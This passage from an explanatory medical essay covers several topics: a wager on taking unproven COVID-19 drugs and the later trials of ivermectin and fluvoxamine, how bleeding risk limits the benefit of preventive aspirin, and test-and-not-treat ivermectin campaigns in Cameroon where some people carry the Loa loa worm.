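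Alexander also gave a real example, the antidepressant fluvoxamine. It had been one of these doubtful candidates until a large randomised trial in 2021 seemed to show that it cut the risk of serious COVID-19 by about 30%.

Alexander then raised several objections. The first was that a drug with a good safety record can still have hidden dangers. Ivermectin, for example, can cause brain injury in people who carry a certain parasitic worm. Alexander thought that for most people the chance of benefit was still larger, and this may be true for a drug that millions have taken. But the expected benefit was only one death averted per 10,000, and a fatal side effect too rare for most trials to detect could cancel it. An unexpected effect is also more likely to be bad than good, because the body already works fairly well.

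Taking twenty drugs at once also risks interactions among 190 possible pairs. Alexander was not very worried, because dangerous interactions are fairly rare and usually predictable. The danger of combining hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, for example, was predictable because doctors knew that both drugs lengthen the QT interval, but many of them prescribed the pair anyway. Alexander conceded that interactions might be a reason to take only the one or two most promising drugs.

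Prescribing doubtful drugs could also weaken patients' trust. Patients already fail to take about a quarter of the drugs they are prescribed, and Alexander expected that many would respond to a list of twenty pills by taking none, including the one that works. This could easily outweigh the benefit of the added drugs. Suppose a proven drug halves a 0.5% risk of death, averting 25 deaths per 10,000 patients. If prescribing a doubtful drug as well leads just 4% of patients to give up the proven one, there is one more death per 10,000, which cancels the doubtful drug's expected benefit.

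Alexander was most bothered by an objection to the 10% figure itself. A website that promoted ivermectin listed about thirty substances with similarly impressive early results, and they can't all work. He imagined onion farmers paying for studies of whether onions cure cancer. Some of the studies would be sloppy and positive, and readers would feel unable to rule out a 1% chance that onions work. Doctors would then prescribe onion extract to every cancer patient, and eggplant farmers would pay for studies of their own.

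If small studies produce good results for almost any substance, those results are hardly evidence that a drug works. Suppose that one in 1,000 candidate drugs works, and that 95% of those have promising early studies, but so do 80% of the useless ones. A drug with promising studies then has a 0.12% chance of working, barely above the original 0.1%. If a working drug cuts deaths by 20% and patients have a 0.5% risk of dying without it, giving the drug to a million people would avert about one death on average, and almost any side effect would cancel that benefit.

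Alexander found it hard to put the chance of the drug working that low when he had only his own scepticism to set against a stack of positive studies. He remained undecided, but thought that medicine as a whole should keep to proven drugs and that the wager might suit a few people who are very good at judging side effects. This seems too generous to the wager, because the result depends almost entirely on whether the chance of the drug working is 10% or 0.1%, and the people most attracted to a drug are the least likely to choose the lower figure.

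### Later trials of ivermectin and fluvoxamine

Large trials have since tested both of Alexander's main examples. The Brazilian part of the TOGETHER trial, published in 2022, compared ivermectin with placebo in high-risk outpatients, with 679 in each group. In the ivermectin group, 14.7% went to hospital or spent more than six hours in an emergency unit, compared with 16.3% on placebo, a relative risk of 0.90 (interval 0.70 to 1.16). In ACTIV-6, an American trial with about 1,600 participants, the median time to recovery was 12 days with ivermectin and 13 with placebo. Ten people on ivermectin went to hospital or died, compared with nine on placebo. A second ACTIV-6 comparison, at a higher dose, also found no benefit.

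PRINCIPLE later tested ivermectin, again without a placebo. Patients on the drug said they recovered about two days sooner, but they were no less likely to go to hospital. Patients given hydroxychloroquine had reported the same gain, and most of them had no confirmed infection.

Fluvoxamine also did worse in later trials after an encouraging result in the TOGETHER trial, where 11% of patients on the drug and 16% on placebo needed hospital care or a long stay in an emergency unit. COVID-OUT, an American trial, found almost no difference in a combined measure of low oxygen, emergency visits, hospital admission and death. ACTIV-6 tested two doses in about 2,500 people in all, and neither dose sped up recovery.

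Either drug could still have some effect despite these trials. The ivermectin result from TOGETHER is compatible with a 20% reduction in hospital care, and too few people died in any of the trials to measure an effect on deaths. But the case for ivermectin rested on early studies that reported very large effects, and the later trials rule out effects that large. Someone who gave ivermectin a 10% chance of working in 2021 should now give it a much lower one.

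### Why recoveries are not evidence

Many doctors who prescribed hydroxychloroquine or ivermectin were convinced that it worked because nearly all of their own patients got better. But when the risk of death is 0.5%, 995 of every 1,000 patients survive on a useless drug and 996 survive on one that cuts deaths by 20%, a difference no doctor could notice.

A doctor whose patients all survive has only weak evidence that the drug works. If the doctor treats 200 such patients, the chance that none of them dies is 37% with a useless drug and 45% with one that works. Someone who initially thought the drug had a 10% chance of working should therefore raise that only to 12%. Even this is too much if the patients were younger or healthier than average, as people who seek early treatment may well be.

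Hospital records have the same weakness. Axfors and colleagues mention that 59% of 1,376 COVID-19 patients in a New York study received hydroxychloroquine in March and April 2020. That is about 800 people, half as many as took it in RECOVERY, but the patients' outcomes could not show whether the drug worked, because doctors had chosen whom to treat.

### Why a trial can be worth more than either choice

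A doctor who must decide today can only give the drug or withhold it, but a health service can also assign it at random to some patients and use the results to decide how to treat the rest.

Suppose a million people will catch the disease, with a 0.5% risk of death, and that the drug has a 10% chance of cutting deaths by 20% but kills one in 10,000 of those who take it. Treating everyone is then as good as treating no one, because the expected benefit and harm are equal. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would need about 70,000 people in each group. If the health service treats the remaining 860,000 people only when the trial succeeds, it saves about 60 lives on average, after allowing for the chance of a false positive. The trial participants lose nothing on average, whichever group they are in.

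Trials are much easier when the baseline risk is high. To detect a 20% reduction in deaths when a quarter of patients die, researchers need only about 1,100 people in each group. RECOVERY's researchers had a clear answer for hospital patients in ten weeks. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* points out that eleven days after the RECOVERY researchers announced that hydroxychloroquine had failed, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had succeeded. If doctors had given both drugs to everyone, they could not have told which drug helped or harmed patients.

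Waiting for a trial harms patients if the drug turns out to work, and the expected harm is greater when the drug is promising and many people are dying. The best way to reduce that harm is to start the trial early and enrol as many patients as possible, so that about half of them get the drug in the meantime. Results from a slow trial may come too late to be useful. Schilling and colleagues think their modest result could have justified wider use of hydroxychloroquine for prevention in 2020, when there were no vaccines, but they published it in 2024, by which time they saw little reason for anyone to take the drug.

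## Daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack

Researchers have tested aspirin in more than 160,000 people without heart disease, so doctors know far more about it than they did about hydroxychloroquine, which they prescribed without knowing whether it worked. Aspirin prevents some heart attacks but also causes bleeding, and the people most likely to have a heart attack are also more likely to bleed. Treating only people at high risk of a heart attack therefore helps less than one would expect.

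### How aspirin prevents clots and causes bleeding

A heart attack usually begins when a fatty deposit in the wall of an artery breaks open. Platelets, which are cell fragments in the blood, clump on the damaged spot, and the resulting clot can block the blood supply to part of the heart. A clot that blocks an artery in the brain causes an ischaemic stroke. Platelets also clump to seal leaking blood vessels, for example in the stomach or the brain.

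Aspirin weakens this clumping by permanently disabling COX-1, an enzyme in the platelets, according to *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), the current advice of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of experts. This makes dangerous clots less likely, but bleeding takes longer to stop. COX-1 also helps protect the stomach lining, so aspirin makes bleeding there more likely to start.

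Much of aspirin's harm comes from the same action that produces its benefit, whereas isoniazid damages the liver by a route unrelated to killing bacteria. Doctors could therefore hope to replace isoniazid with a safer drug that worked as well.

### The 2009 meta-analysis

The Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration (2009), in *Aspirin in the primary and secondary prevention of vascular disease*, combined the individual records of 95,000 participants in six randomised trials. Almost none had a history of heart attack or stroke. Each year 0.57% of those not assigned to aspirin had a serious vascular event (a heart attack, a stroke or a death from vascular disease), compared with 0.51% of those assigned to it, a relative risk reduction of 12%. That calculation includes strokes caused by bleeding. Major bleeds outside the brain, which it does not include, rose with aspirin from 0.07% to 0.10%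 a year.

For every 10,000 people who took aspirin for a year, it prevented about 6 vascular events and caused 3 major bleeds. Most of the prevented events were nonfatal heart attacks. The rate of death from vascular disease was 0.19% a year with or without aspirin.

The equal death rates are a good argument for waiting to start aspirin until after a first heart attack or stroke. Most people in the comparison groups who survived a heart attack probably started aspirin afterwards, so the trials in effect compared starting aspirin immediately with starting it after a first event. Waiting did not measurably increase deaths, and it can spare people decades of extra bleeding risk, but the first event may be a disabling stroke.

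Aspirin is much more clearly worthwhile for people who have already had a heart attack or stroke. In 16 trials among such patients, it lowered the yearly rate of serious vascular events from 8.2% to 6.7%, or by 150 events per 10,000 patients a year. The relative reduction in major coronary events (mainly heart attacks) was 20%, about the same as the 18% in healthy people, but the absolute benefit was far larger because these patients had a far higher baseline risk.

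This suggests that treating the healthy people with the highest baseline risk would improve the balance, and many guidelines recommended doing so. Those guidelines were based on the assumption that bleeding risk was the same for everyone or depended only on age. But the Trialists found that being ten years older, being male, smoking, having diabetes and having higher blood pressure each roughly doubled the risk of a major coronary event, and that most of these factors raised the risk of bleeding almost as much.

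### When the harm rises with the baseline risk

The number of people helped rises steadily from zero as baseline risk increases. In Glasziou and Irwig's fixed-harm model, the number harmed stays the same at every level of baseline risk, so above the break-even risk, the benefit exceeds the harm by a growing margin.

Aspirin's harm line also slopes upwards. The drug increases major bleeds by about half, so it causes more extra bleeds in people who were already more likely to bleed. If the harm line climbs a little less steeply than the benefit line, the two may still cross, but the gap between them widens slowly after that point. If harm rises in exact proportion to baseline risk, both lines start at zero and never cross, so the drug is worth giving either to everyone or to no one.

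Suppose that 2,000 people have a 12% risk of a vascular event over ten years and another 8,000 have a 3% risk. A drug prevents one in eight of these events and causes 60 major bleeds if all 10,000 take it. The harm weight is 1. Under the fixed-harm model, everyone has a 0.6% risk of an extra bleed. Under the rising-harm model, the risk is 1.4% in the high-risk group and 0.4% in the others.

| Group | Vascular events prevented | Extra bleeds, fixed harm | Net | Extra bleeds, rising harm | Net |
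|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at high risk | 30 | 12 | +18 | 28 | +2 |
| 8,000 others | 30 | 48 | −18 | 32 | −2 |
| Everyone | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The benefits and harms of treating everyone cancel out. Treating only the high-risk group produces a net gain of 18 under the fixed-harm model but 2 under the rising-harm model, although the score used to select patients is equally accurate in both.

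The gain of 2 is also fragile. If the extra harm is a + b × baseline risk, where a is the part that everyone shares and b is how steeply harm rises, then:

break-even risk = a × harm weight ÷ (relative risk reduction − b × harm weight)

In the example, the risk of an extra bleed rises by 1 percentage point when baseline risk rises by 9, so b is about 0.111. If the relative risk reduction were 11% instead of 12.5%, the denominator would be negative and there would be no break-even risk, because the drug would do slightly more harm than good even in people at high risk. Under the fixed-harm model, the same change would raise the break-even risk only from 4.8% to 5.5%.

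The weight given to a bleed also becomes more important. If a bleed is half as bad as a vascular event, the rising-harm model gives a net gain of 16 in the high-risk group and 14 among the others, so everyone should take the drug. Asking patients how much they would mind a bleed may then be more useful than calculating their risk of a heart attack.

A doctor can allow for both risks by estimating each patient's benefit and harm separately. *A generalised model for individualising a treatment recommendation based on group-level evidence* (2013) recommends treating a patient when their absolute risk reduction exceeds their extra risk of harm multiplied by their own harm weight. Algra and Greving's *Aspirin in CVD primary prevention* (2009) took a similar approach for the general population, updating an earlier economic analysis so that bleeding risk rose in proportion to vascular risk. By this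 analysis, Algra himself, a 55-year-old man with slightly raised cholesterol, did not need aspirin. The results were sensitive to how much people dislike taking a pill every day, a small burden that falls on everyone treated.

### Three trials published in 2018

Researchers then tested aspirin in three groups who might benefit more: people with several risk factors, people with diabetes and older people. In each trial, they randomly assigned participants to 100 mg of aspirin a day or a placebo.

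| Trial | Participants | Length | Vascular events, placebo | Vascular events, aspirin | Bleeds, placebo | Bleeds, aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARRIVE | 12,546 with several risk factors, no diabetes | 5 years | 4.5% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| ASCEND | 15,480 with diabetes | 7.4 years | 9.6% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| ASPREE | 19,114 older people, mostly 70 or over | 4.7 years | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

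The figures are not directly comparable between trials. ARRIVE's figures include all bleeds in the stomach or gut, most of them mild, whereas those for the other two trials cover major bleeds of any kind. The vascular outcomes also differ, because ASPREE's included admissions for heart failure, which aspirin would not be expected to prevent.

Gaziano, Brotons and colleagues (2018), in *Use of aspirin to reduce risk of initial vascular events in patients*, reported that the vascular event rate in the ARRIVE trial was 0.96 times as high with aspirin as with placebo (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.13), so the trial neither shows a benefit nor rules one out. For every 10,000 people over five years, aspirin caused 19 moderate or severe bleeds and may have prevented 19 vascular events. Among participants who kept taking their tablets, heart attacks were about half as common with aspirin as with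 placebo. But people may have left the trial because they developed chest pain and needed aspirin, so this comparison was no longer randomized.

The ASCEND trial is the best test of targeting aspirin at higher-risk people. People with diabetes seemed good candidates because they generally have two to three times the usual risk of vascular events. But *ASCEND* describes how the trial's designers already knew from the 2009 analysis that diabetes also increases bleeding. Bowman, Mafham and colleagues, in *Effects of Aspirin for Primary Prevention in Persons with Diabetes Mellitus*, found that aspirin reduced the relative risk of vascular events by 12% (3% to 21%), the same as in 2009, and made major bleeds 29% more common. The number needed to treat was about 91 and the number needed to harm about 112.

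Per 10,000 people a year, aspirin prevented about 15 vascular events and caused about 12 major bleeds, compared with 6 and 3 in the 2009 analysis. The benefit more than doubled in this higher-risk group, but the harm quadrupled. Part of the increase in harm comes from a broader definition of a major bleed, which included bleeding in the brain and the eye.

In ASCEND, bleeds closely balanced the benefit of aspirin even among participants with a five-year vascular risk of 10% or more, according to HCPLive's *ASCEND Unable to Discern Reward or Risk in Aspirin for Diabetes Mellitus*. If the harm were fixed, these participants, who had the highest risk, should have gained clearly from aspirin. The result fits the rising-harm model much better. A patient who fears a heart attack far more than a stomach bleed could still reasonably take aspirin.

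The ASPREE participants had a median age of 74. Their rate of vascular events was 0.95 times as high with aspirin as with placebo (0.83 to 1.08), and their rate of major bleeds was 1.38 times as high (1.18 to 1.62). Bleeding inside the skull, which is often worse than a heart attack, affected 107 people on aspirin and 72 on placebo. For every 10,000 people, that is about 37 extra cases, compared with 24 vascular events that aspirin may have prevented. By the last year of the trial, about two thirds of participants were still taking their tablets, so the trial may understate both the benefit and the harm of taking aspirin consistently.

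### Why the benefit shrank

Researchers in two of the trials expected far more heart attacks and strokes than occurred. ARRIVE participants had an average ten-year risk of about 17% according to a standard calculator, but the observed rate on placebo was equivalent to 8.8%, even including milder events that the calculator does not count. ASPREE's planners expected 22.4 vascular events per 1,000 people a year, but 11.3 occurred.

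The baseline risk had fallen, as it did with COVID-19, though over decades instead of months. Doctors were treating high blood pressure more effectively, fewer people smoked, and cholesterol-lowering statins had become common. In ARRIVE, 43% of participants took a statin. An ASCEND researcher told DAIC (2018) that most participants in that trial were already taking protective treatments such as statins and blood-pressure drugs. Most of the early aspirin trials took place before statins were widely used.

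The Trialists had foreseen the problem in 2009. If statins and other measures halve the risk of a vascular event, aspirin has half as many events left to prevent. In their trials, aspirin prevented 6 events per 10,000 people a year and caused 3 extra bleeds. With the risk halved, it would prevent only about 3 events, while the 3 extra bleeds would remain. Lower blood pressure and less smoking probably also prevent some bleeds, so they should weaken the case for aspirin less than statins do.

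Gaziano and colleagues suggest other reasons for ARRIVE's low event rate. Risk calculators built on old data may overestimate risk today, and family doctors may have failed to report some heart attacks that hospitals treated. Missed events would make the fall in risk look larger than it was.

Aspirin's relative effect seems to have changed less than the baseline risk. *Antithrombotic Therapy in Primary and Secondary Prevention of Coronary Artery Disease* cites a meta-analysis of 13 old and new trials in which aspirin lowered the rate of vascular events by 11%, close to the 12% found in the 2009 analysis. The effect on non-fatal heart attacks may have weakened, from a 23% reduction in the 2009 analysis to 12% in the low-dose trials that the Task Force later combined. Many participants in the newer trials stopped taking their tablets, which could explain part of that difference.

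### How the Task Force changed its advice

Early American advice rested largely on two trials. In the Physicians' Health Study of 1989, male doctors who took aspirin had 44% fewer heart attacks. In the Women's Health Study of 2005, women who took aspirin had 17% fewer strokes. So the Task Force's 2009 statement made separate recommendations for men and women, as *Redefining the Roles of Aspirin across the Spectrum of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* recounts. The Trialists thought the difference between men and women was probably due to chance, because it did not appear in patients who already had vascular disease. Algra and Greving were less willing to dismiss the difference.

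In 2016 the Task Force recommended aspirin for people aged 50 to 59 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%. It left the decision to the individual for people in their sixties with the same risk. The advice applied only to people who were not at increased risk of bleeding and were willing to take aspirin for at least ten years. The Task Force set the ten-year condition partly because long-term use also seemed to prevent bowel cancer.

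By 2022 the Task Force no longer considered the cancer evidence adequate. In the Women's Health Study, an apparent reduction in bowel cancer did not persist in later follow-up, and in ASPREE, deaths from bowel cancer were more common with aspirin. Without a cancer benefit, aspirin was worth taking only if its benefits to the heart and brain outweighed its harms.

The new advice is weaker at every age for which the Task Force had previously supported aspirin. It says that people aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year risk of at least 10% should decide individually, and that people aged 60 or over should not start. The Task Force based the advice on a computer model and 13 trials that tested for benefit in a total of 161,680 participants. In the low-dose trials, aspirin increased major stomach and gut bleeds by 58% and bleeding inside the skull by 31%, and had no clear effect on deaths.

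The model simulated people who started aspirin at different ages and levels of risk, and calculated the years of life gained or lost over a lifetime. It also calculated quality-adjusted years, in which a year of poor health counts for less than a year of good health.

| Age at starting aspirin | Quality-adjusted years | Years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 40–59, ten-year risk of at least 10% | Modest gain | Modest gain |
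| 60–69 | Slight loss to slight gain, depending on risk | Mostly a loss |
| 70–79 | Loss at nearly every level of risk | Loss at nearly every level of risk |

The Task Force most clearly advises against starting aspirin for people in their seventies, even though they have the highest baseline risk of a heart attack. This is nearly the reverse of the usual practice of treating the people at highest risk. A 50-year-old and a 70-year-old may both have a 15% ten-year risk, but much of the older person's risk comes from age, which also makes bleeding more common. The age limit therefore serves mainly as a rough measure of bleeding risk, much as the old age limit of 35 for isoniazid was a rough measure of the risk of liver damage.

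The age limit applies to starting aspirin, not to continuing it. Someone who already had a 10% risk at 50 will usually have a much higher risk at 65 than someone who first reaches 10% at 65. Based on the model, it may be reasonable for the person at higher risk to stop at about 75.

Who meets a 10% threshold also depends on the risk calculator. American cholesterol guidance now recommends PREVENT, a newer set of equations on which a ten-year risk of 3% is roughly equivalent to 7.5% on the old ones, according to epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026). By the same ratio, the Task Force's 10% would become about 4%. A doctor who switches to PREVENT but keeps the 10% threshold will offer aspirin to far fewer people.

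### Guidance in 2026

In a June 2026 statement, the American College of Cardiology said doctors may consider low-dose aspirin for people aged 40 to 70 who have a higher cardiovascular risk and no increased risk of bleeding, and advised against routine use after 70 (summarised in Guideline Central, 2026). The college and the American Heart Association had set the same age range in 2019, as Cleveland Clinic's *Draft USPSTF Guidance Brings Welcome Change in Advice on Aspirin* notes.

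The college and the Task Force therefore disagree about people in their sixties. The disagreement matters little for most of them, because the model's results at that age were close to zero. ADA News' *Preventive aspirin use following updated guidelines* describes a U.S. national survey of 18,294 people in which preventive use of aspirin fell by more than six percentage points after the guidelines changed.

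### Choosing patients by a heart scan or a bleeding score

Targeting aspirin would work better with a measure that predicts heart attacks but not bleeding. The leading candidate is the coronary calcium score, which doctors calculate from a scan of calcium deposits in the heart's arteries. Calcium is a sign of arterial disease itself, whereas age and blood pressure only make the disease more likely, so the score may separate the risk of a heart attack from the risk of bleeding better than age does.

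The main evidence comes from MESA, an American study that has followed thousands of people since they had the scan. In a 2014 analysis of 4,229 participants who were not taking aspirin, those with scores of at least 100 would likely benefit on balance from taking it, while those with a score of zero would likely be harmed on balance. *The role of coronary artery calcium in allocating pharmacotherapy for primary prevention* reports that a society of heart-scan specialists then recommended strongly considering aspirin for most people with scores above 100 and no elevated bleeding risk. A later analysis of 3,540 participants under 70 reached similar conclusions.

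But the researchers in these analyses measured how often people had heart attacks and assumed what aspirin would have done, because nobody received it as part of the study. The 2014 analysis assumed that aspirin prevents 18% of coronary events and that over five years it causes extra bleeds in 0.13% of people aged 45 to 59, 0.46% of those aged 60 to 69 and 0.56% of those aged 70 to 84, according to *Subclinical cardiovascular disease and utility of coronary artery calcium score*. If a bleed and a coronary event count equally, the break-even five-year coronary risks are 0.7%, 2.6% and 3.1%. The later analysis also tried a relative reduction of only 9%, which would double all three. A calcium score that justifies aspirin at 55 may therefore not justify it at 65.

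A high score is also a good reason to take a statin, which would remove much of the risk that aspirin is meant to reduce. The case against aspirin at a score of zero is stronger than the case for it at 100, because people with little risk of a heart attack have little to gain even if the assumed relative effect is somewhat wrong.

Doctors can also select patients by their risk of bleeding. The 2026 statement says that aspirin does net harm in people at high bleeding risk, whatever their calcium score or cardiovascular risk. It mentions three scores that can help weigh the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding, but researchers developed them for patients with stents, so they may be less accurate in healthy people. For now, it may be as useful to ask patients about past stomach ulcers and regular use of steroids or anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, all of which make bleeding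 more likely.

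## Ivermectin where some people carry the Loa loa worm

Aspirin is hard to target because the people it could help most are also more likely to bleed. Ivermectin, which communities across Africa take against river blindness, is easier to target. It is very safe for nearly everyone. Its worst harm falls on the few people whose blood contains huge numbers of another parasite, the Loa loa worm, and a finger-prick test can identify them.

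### Treating whole communities

Blackflies spread the worm that causes river blindness. The adult worms release larvae into the skin and eyes, causing itching, skin damage and eventually loss of sight. *Usability, acceptability, and cost of the SD BIOLINE Ov16 rapid diagnostic test* cites estimates that 19.6 million people had the infection in 2021 and that 1.15 million had vision loss from it in 2017.

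Ivermectin kills the larvae, but most adult worms survive and produce more, so people need a dose once or twice a year for many years. Health workers give it to nearly everyone aged five or over in an affected community without testing them for river blindness, which leaves fewer larvae for blackflies to pass on. Merck, the manufacturer, donates the drug. Programmes treated 171.6 million people in 2024, according to WHO's *Elimination of human onchocerciasis* (2025). Many of them were not infected, but an unnecessary dose rarely causes more than a few days of mild symptoms.

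### The danger from Loa loa

More than 15 million people in Central Africa have Loa loa, the African eye worm, which spreads through the bites of deer flies. Many carriers have no detectable larvae in their blood, while others have more than 100,000 per millilitre.

Ivermectin quickly paralyses these larvae, which then probably drift into the small blood vessels of the brain and block them. Three to five days after taking the drug, the patient may become confused and fall into a coma. Boullé, Pion and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Loa loa microfilaremia thresholds*, report that programmes recorded more than 500 cases of this brain illness, called encephalopathy, between 1990 and 2017, about 60 of them fatal. (Scott Alexander was referring to this danger when he discussed taking ivermectin for COVID-19.)

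Boullé and colleagues combined two trials in Cameroon, from 1995–96 and 2005, in which researchers counted the Loa loa larvae in 10,506 people before their first dose of ivermectin. A reaction counted as serious if the patient needed full-time help for at least a week or had signs of brain illness.

| Loa loa larvae per millilitre | People | Serious reactions | Share with a serious reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
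| None found | 7,534 | 0 | 0% |
| 1–2,000 | 1,425 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,001–8,000 | 704 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 8,001–30,000 | 599 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 30,001–50,000 | 133 | 7 | 5.3% |
| Over 50,000 | 111 | 28 | 25.2% |

The 244 people with more than 30,000 larvae per millilitre made up 2.3% of the total but had 35 of the 38 serious reactions. Not treating them would have prevented 92% of these reactions.

In a statistical model fitted to the same data, the estimated risk is 0.1% at a count of 8,000, 1% at 20,000, 2.8% at 30,000 and 37% at 100,000. Men in their thirties are at particular risk, and nobody knows why. At a count of 20,000, their estimated risk is 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for women aged 20 or under. The estimates for such small groups are rough because the data include only 38 reactions.

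Only two of the 38 patients had encephalopathy, and both recovered. Boullé and colleagues list eight patients with encephalopathy, six of them from other studies, whose larval counts before treatment were known. All eight had more than 50,000 larvae per millilitre.

### Treating everyone or no one

Duke (2003), in *Overview*, wrote that mass treatment could protect many people from blindness and skin disease but would cause severe and sometimes fatal reactions in a few. Programmes decided whether to treat based on how common river blindness was. Where at least 20% of people had the lumps under the skin that adult river blindness worms cause, health workers treated everyone and watched for reactions. Where fewer did, programmes generally did not offer ivermectin. *Multidimensional complexities of filariasis control* points out that over 90% of the people treated in such places might have had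 no infection.

In 1999, 23 of the first 6,000 or so people to take ivermectin in the health district of Okola, Cameroon, developed encephalopathy and three died, so the health ministry stopped the campaign. It later resumed treatment in the five parts of the district where river blindness was more common, but not in the other six.

At that rate, ivermectin causes about 38 cases of encephalopathy per 10,000 people. If encephalopathy is as bad as going blind, the drug must prevent as many cases of blindness to offset that harm. But the danger comes almost entirely from the first dose, because that dose keeps the number of larvae low for a year or more. In one analysis, only one of 57 people whose larval count started above 20,000 was still above it a year later. Over a 15-year programme, the drug would therefore have to prevent only two or three cases of blindness per 10,000 people a year.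 That is more plausible where river blindness is common.

Rates of encephalopathy are usually much lower than in Okola. *Ivermectin to reduce malaria transmission I* gives a range of 1 to 11 cases per 10,000 people treated in Loa loa areas.

Withholding ivermectin from whole districts protects the few people it could seriously harm, but denies the drug to everyone else. A 2013 survey of the six untreated parts of Okola found lumps, a sign of river blindness, in 6% to 40% of people, depending on the area. The disease was therefore no longer rare in at least some of these areas, if it ever had been. *Implications for annual retesting after a test-and-not-treat strategy for onchocerciasis elimination* (Pion, Nana-Djeunga and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 14 million people across Africa lived in places that needed some other strategy in 2015.

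### Testing each person in Okola

Kamgno, Pion and colleagues returned to the six untreated areas in 2015 with the LoaScope, a smartphone attached to a simple microscope (*“Test and not treat” for onchocerciasis control*, 2017). A health worker pricks the person's finger and draws a little blood into a thin glass tube. The phone films the blood and counts the larvae within two to three minutes. Operators needed one hour of training.

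The researchers first set the cut-off at 26,000 larvae per millilitre, a little below 30,000, the level above which encephalopathy had occurred. Two weeks later, someone with a count of 24,599 had bleeding on the surface of the eye after taking ivermectin. The reaction was not serious, but the researchers lowered the cut-off to 20,000 as a precaution.

The researchers invited all 22,842 residents aged five or over, and 16,259 came for testing. They excluded 340 (2.1%) because of their Loa loa count, and another 397 because they were pregnant, breastfeeding, ill or drunk. The remaining 15,522 took ivermectin. Medical teams visited each village four times over the next six days to look for side effects. They found no serious reactions, but 934 people had mild ones, such as itching, tiredness and headache, which all cleared up within a week.

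By the rule of three, the true rate of serious reactions could still be as high as 1.9 per 10,000, which is 95% below the rate of encephalopathy in 1999. The break-even risk would fall by the same proportion, so testing people first could make ivermectin worth giving where river blindness is too rare to justify treating them without a test.

The programme lost little of the benefit by excluding some people because of Loa loa. Blood tests found antibodies to the river blindness worm, a sign of exposure, in 22% of the people who took ivermectin and 33.5% of those excluded for Loa loa. The programme therefore treated about 3,415 people with antibodies and left out 114, reaching 97% of those most likely to need the drug.

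| Choice for the 15,862 people otherwise fit for ivermectin | People treated | Treated people with river blindness antibodies | Cases of encephalopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 15,862 | about 3,530 | 3 to 60 expected |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude people with high counts | 15,522 | about 3,415 | 0 observed |

The range in the first row is wide because the evidence conflicts. Kamgno and colleagues applied the 1999 rates to everyone they tested and concluded that they had prevented at least 62 cases of encephalopathy and 8 deaths. But in the two earlier trials, only two of the 244 people with more than 30,000 larvae per millilitre had encephalopathy. At that rate, the 340 excluded people would have had about three cases, plus several dozen other serious reactions. The 1999 campaign may have had more cases by chance, or because more people in Okola had extremely high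 counts. Excluding the 340 people was worthwhile on either estimate.

### When exclusion works this well

If serious reactions were equally likely in everyone, leaving out 2% of people would prevent only 2% of the reactions. No small group accounts for most of the harm from isoniazid or aspirin, so doctors could not prevent most of it this way. As with aspirin, the people most at risk from ivermectin also have somewhat more to gain from it, because they are more likely to have been exposed to river blindness. But there are so few of them that leaving them out barely reduces the total benefit.

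The test must also miss very few of the people in danger. Kamgno and colleagues checked the phone's results against ordinary microscope slides. Of the people the phone placed below 20,000, 99.7% were also below it on the slide, so about 50 of those who took ivermectin were probably above the cut-off. None had a serious reaction, presumably because most were only slightly over. The gap between 20,000 and the counts at which encephalopathy occurs allows for errors of this size.

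A false positive on the LoaScope is nearly harmless, unlike one on the tuberculosis skin test, because the person only misses a dose of ivermectin.

A much lower cut-off would prevent few additional serious reactions. In the two earlier trials, excluding everyone above 30,000 would have prevented one serious reaction for every seven people left out. Lowering the cut-off to 8,000 would have excluded another 599 people and prevented two more reactions, or one for every 300. Boullé and colleagues nevertheless recommend 8,000 for patients whom doctors treat individually for Loa loa, because these patients can take another drug or go to hospital for observation. A village campaign can't offer that to hundreds of people.

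### The cost of testing

Lenk, Moungui and colleagues (2019), in *A Test-and-Not-Treat Strategy for Onchocerciasis Elimination in Loa loa–coendemic Areas*, calculated the cost of a 2017–18 testing and treatment campaign in Soa, another district in Cameroon. Local health workers and volunteers did most of the work. The campaign tested 30,808 people, excluded 245 for high *Loa loa* counts and treated 29,748, again without a serious reaction. It cost $9.50 per person treated, not counting the donated ivermectin. Lenk and colleagues expect a routine programme, with less supervision and cheaper equipment, to cost about $5.40 per person.

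Testing is better value where more people have high Loa loa counts. In Koulou, a rural part of Soa, 3.7% of the people tested were over the cut-off, and the campaign cost about $390 for each person it excluded. In Soa town, where only 0.5% were over the cut-off, it cost about $1,780 per person excluded. Both figures overstate the cost of the test because they include the rest of the campaign.

Poor attendance was a bigger problem than cost. Only 42% of Soa's population took ivermectin, although the World Health Organization advises programmes to treat 80% of those eligible. Loa loa larvae circulate in the blood mainly around midday, so health workers have to test between 10 am and 4 pm, when many people are at work or school. In Okola, 6,583 people stayed away, 19 times as many as were excluded because of Loa loa. Kamgno and colleagues think most of them were afraid because of the deaths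 in 1999. Such fear may help explain why river blindness persists in some Loa loa areas after many years of treatment, according to *HISTONCHO*.

Excluding people with high Loa loa counts only slightly delays the elimination of river blindness. In the computer model used in *Feasibility of Onchocerciasis Elimination Using a “Test-and-not-treat” Strategy*, conventional mass treatment takes 14 to 16 years to nearly eliminate the infection where 30% to 40% of people are infected at the start. Leaving out people with high counts extends this by at most a year and a half, and by less than six months if they make up 2.5% of the population or fewer.

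### Testing again in later years

Programmes would save a lot of money if they had to test each person only once. Pion and colleagues repeated the campaign in Okola in 2017, 18 months after the first, and matched the records of 6,983 people who took part both times. Of the 6,692 who had taken ivermectin in 2015, only two had Loa loa counts that had risen above 20,000, to 20,499 and 23,208. Both counts were far below those at which encephalopathy is known to occur.

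People who have taken ivermectin within the past 18 months can take it again without another test if health workers can recognise them. Recognising them was difficult in Okola because few people brought the cards they had received in 2015 and the spelling of names varied. Pion and colleagues suggest using photographs, signatures or fingerprints to identify people.

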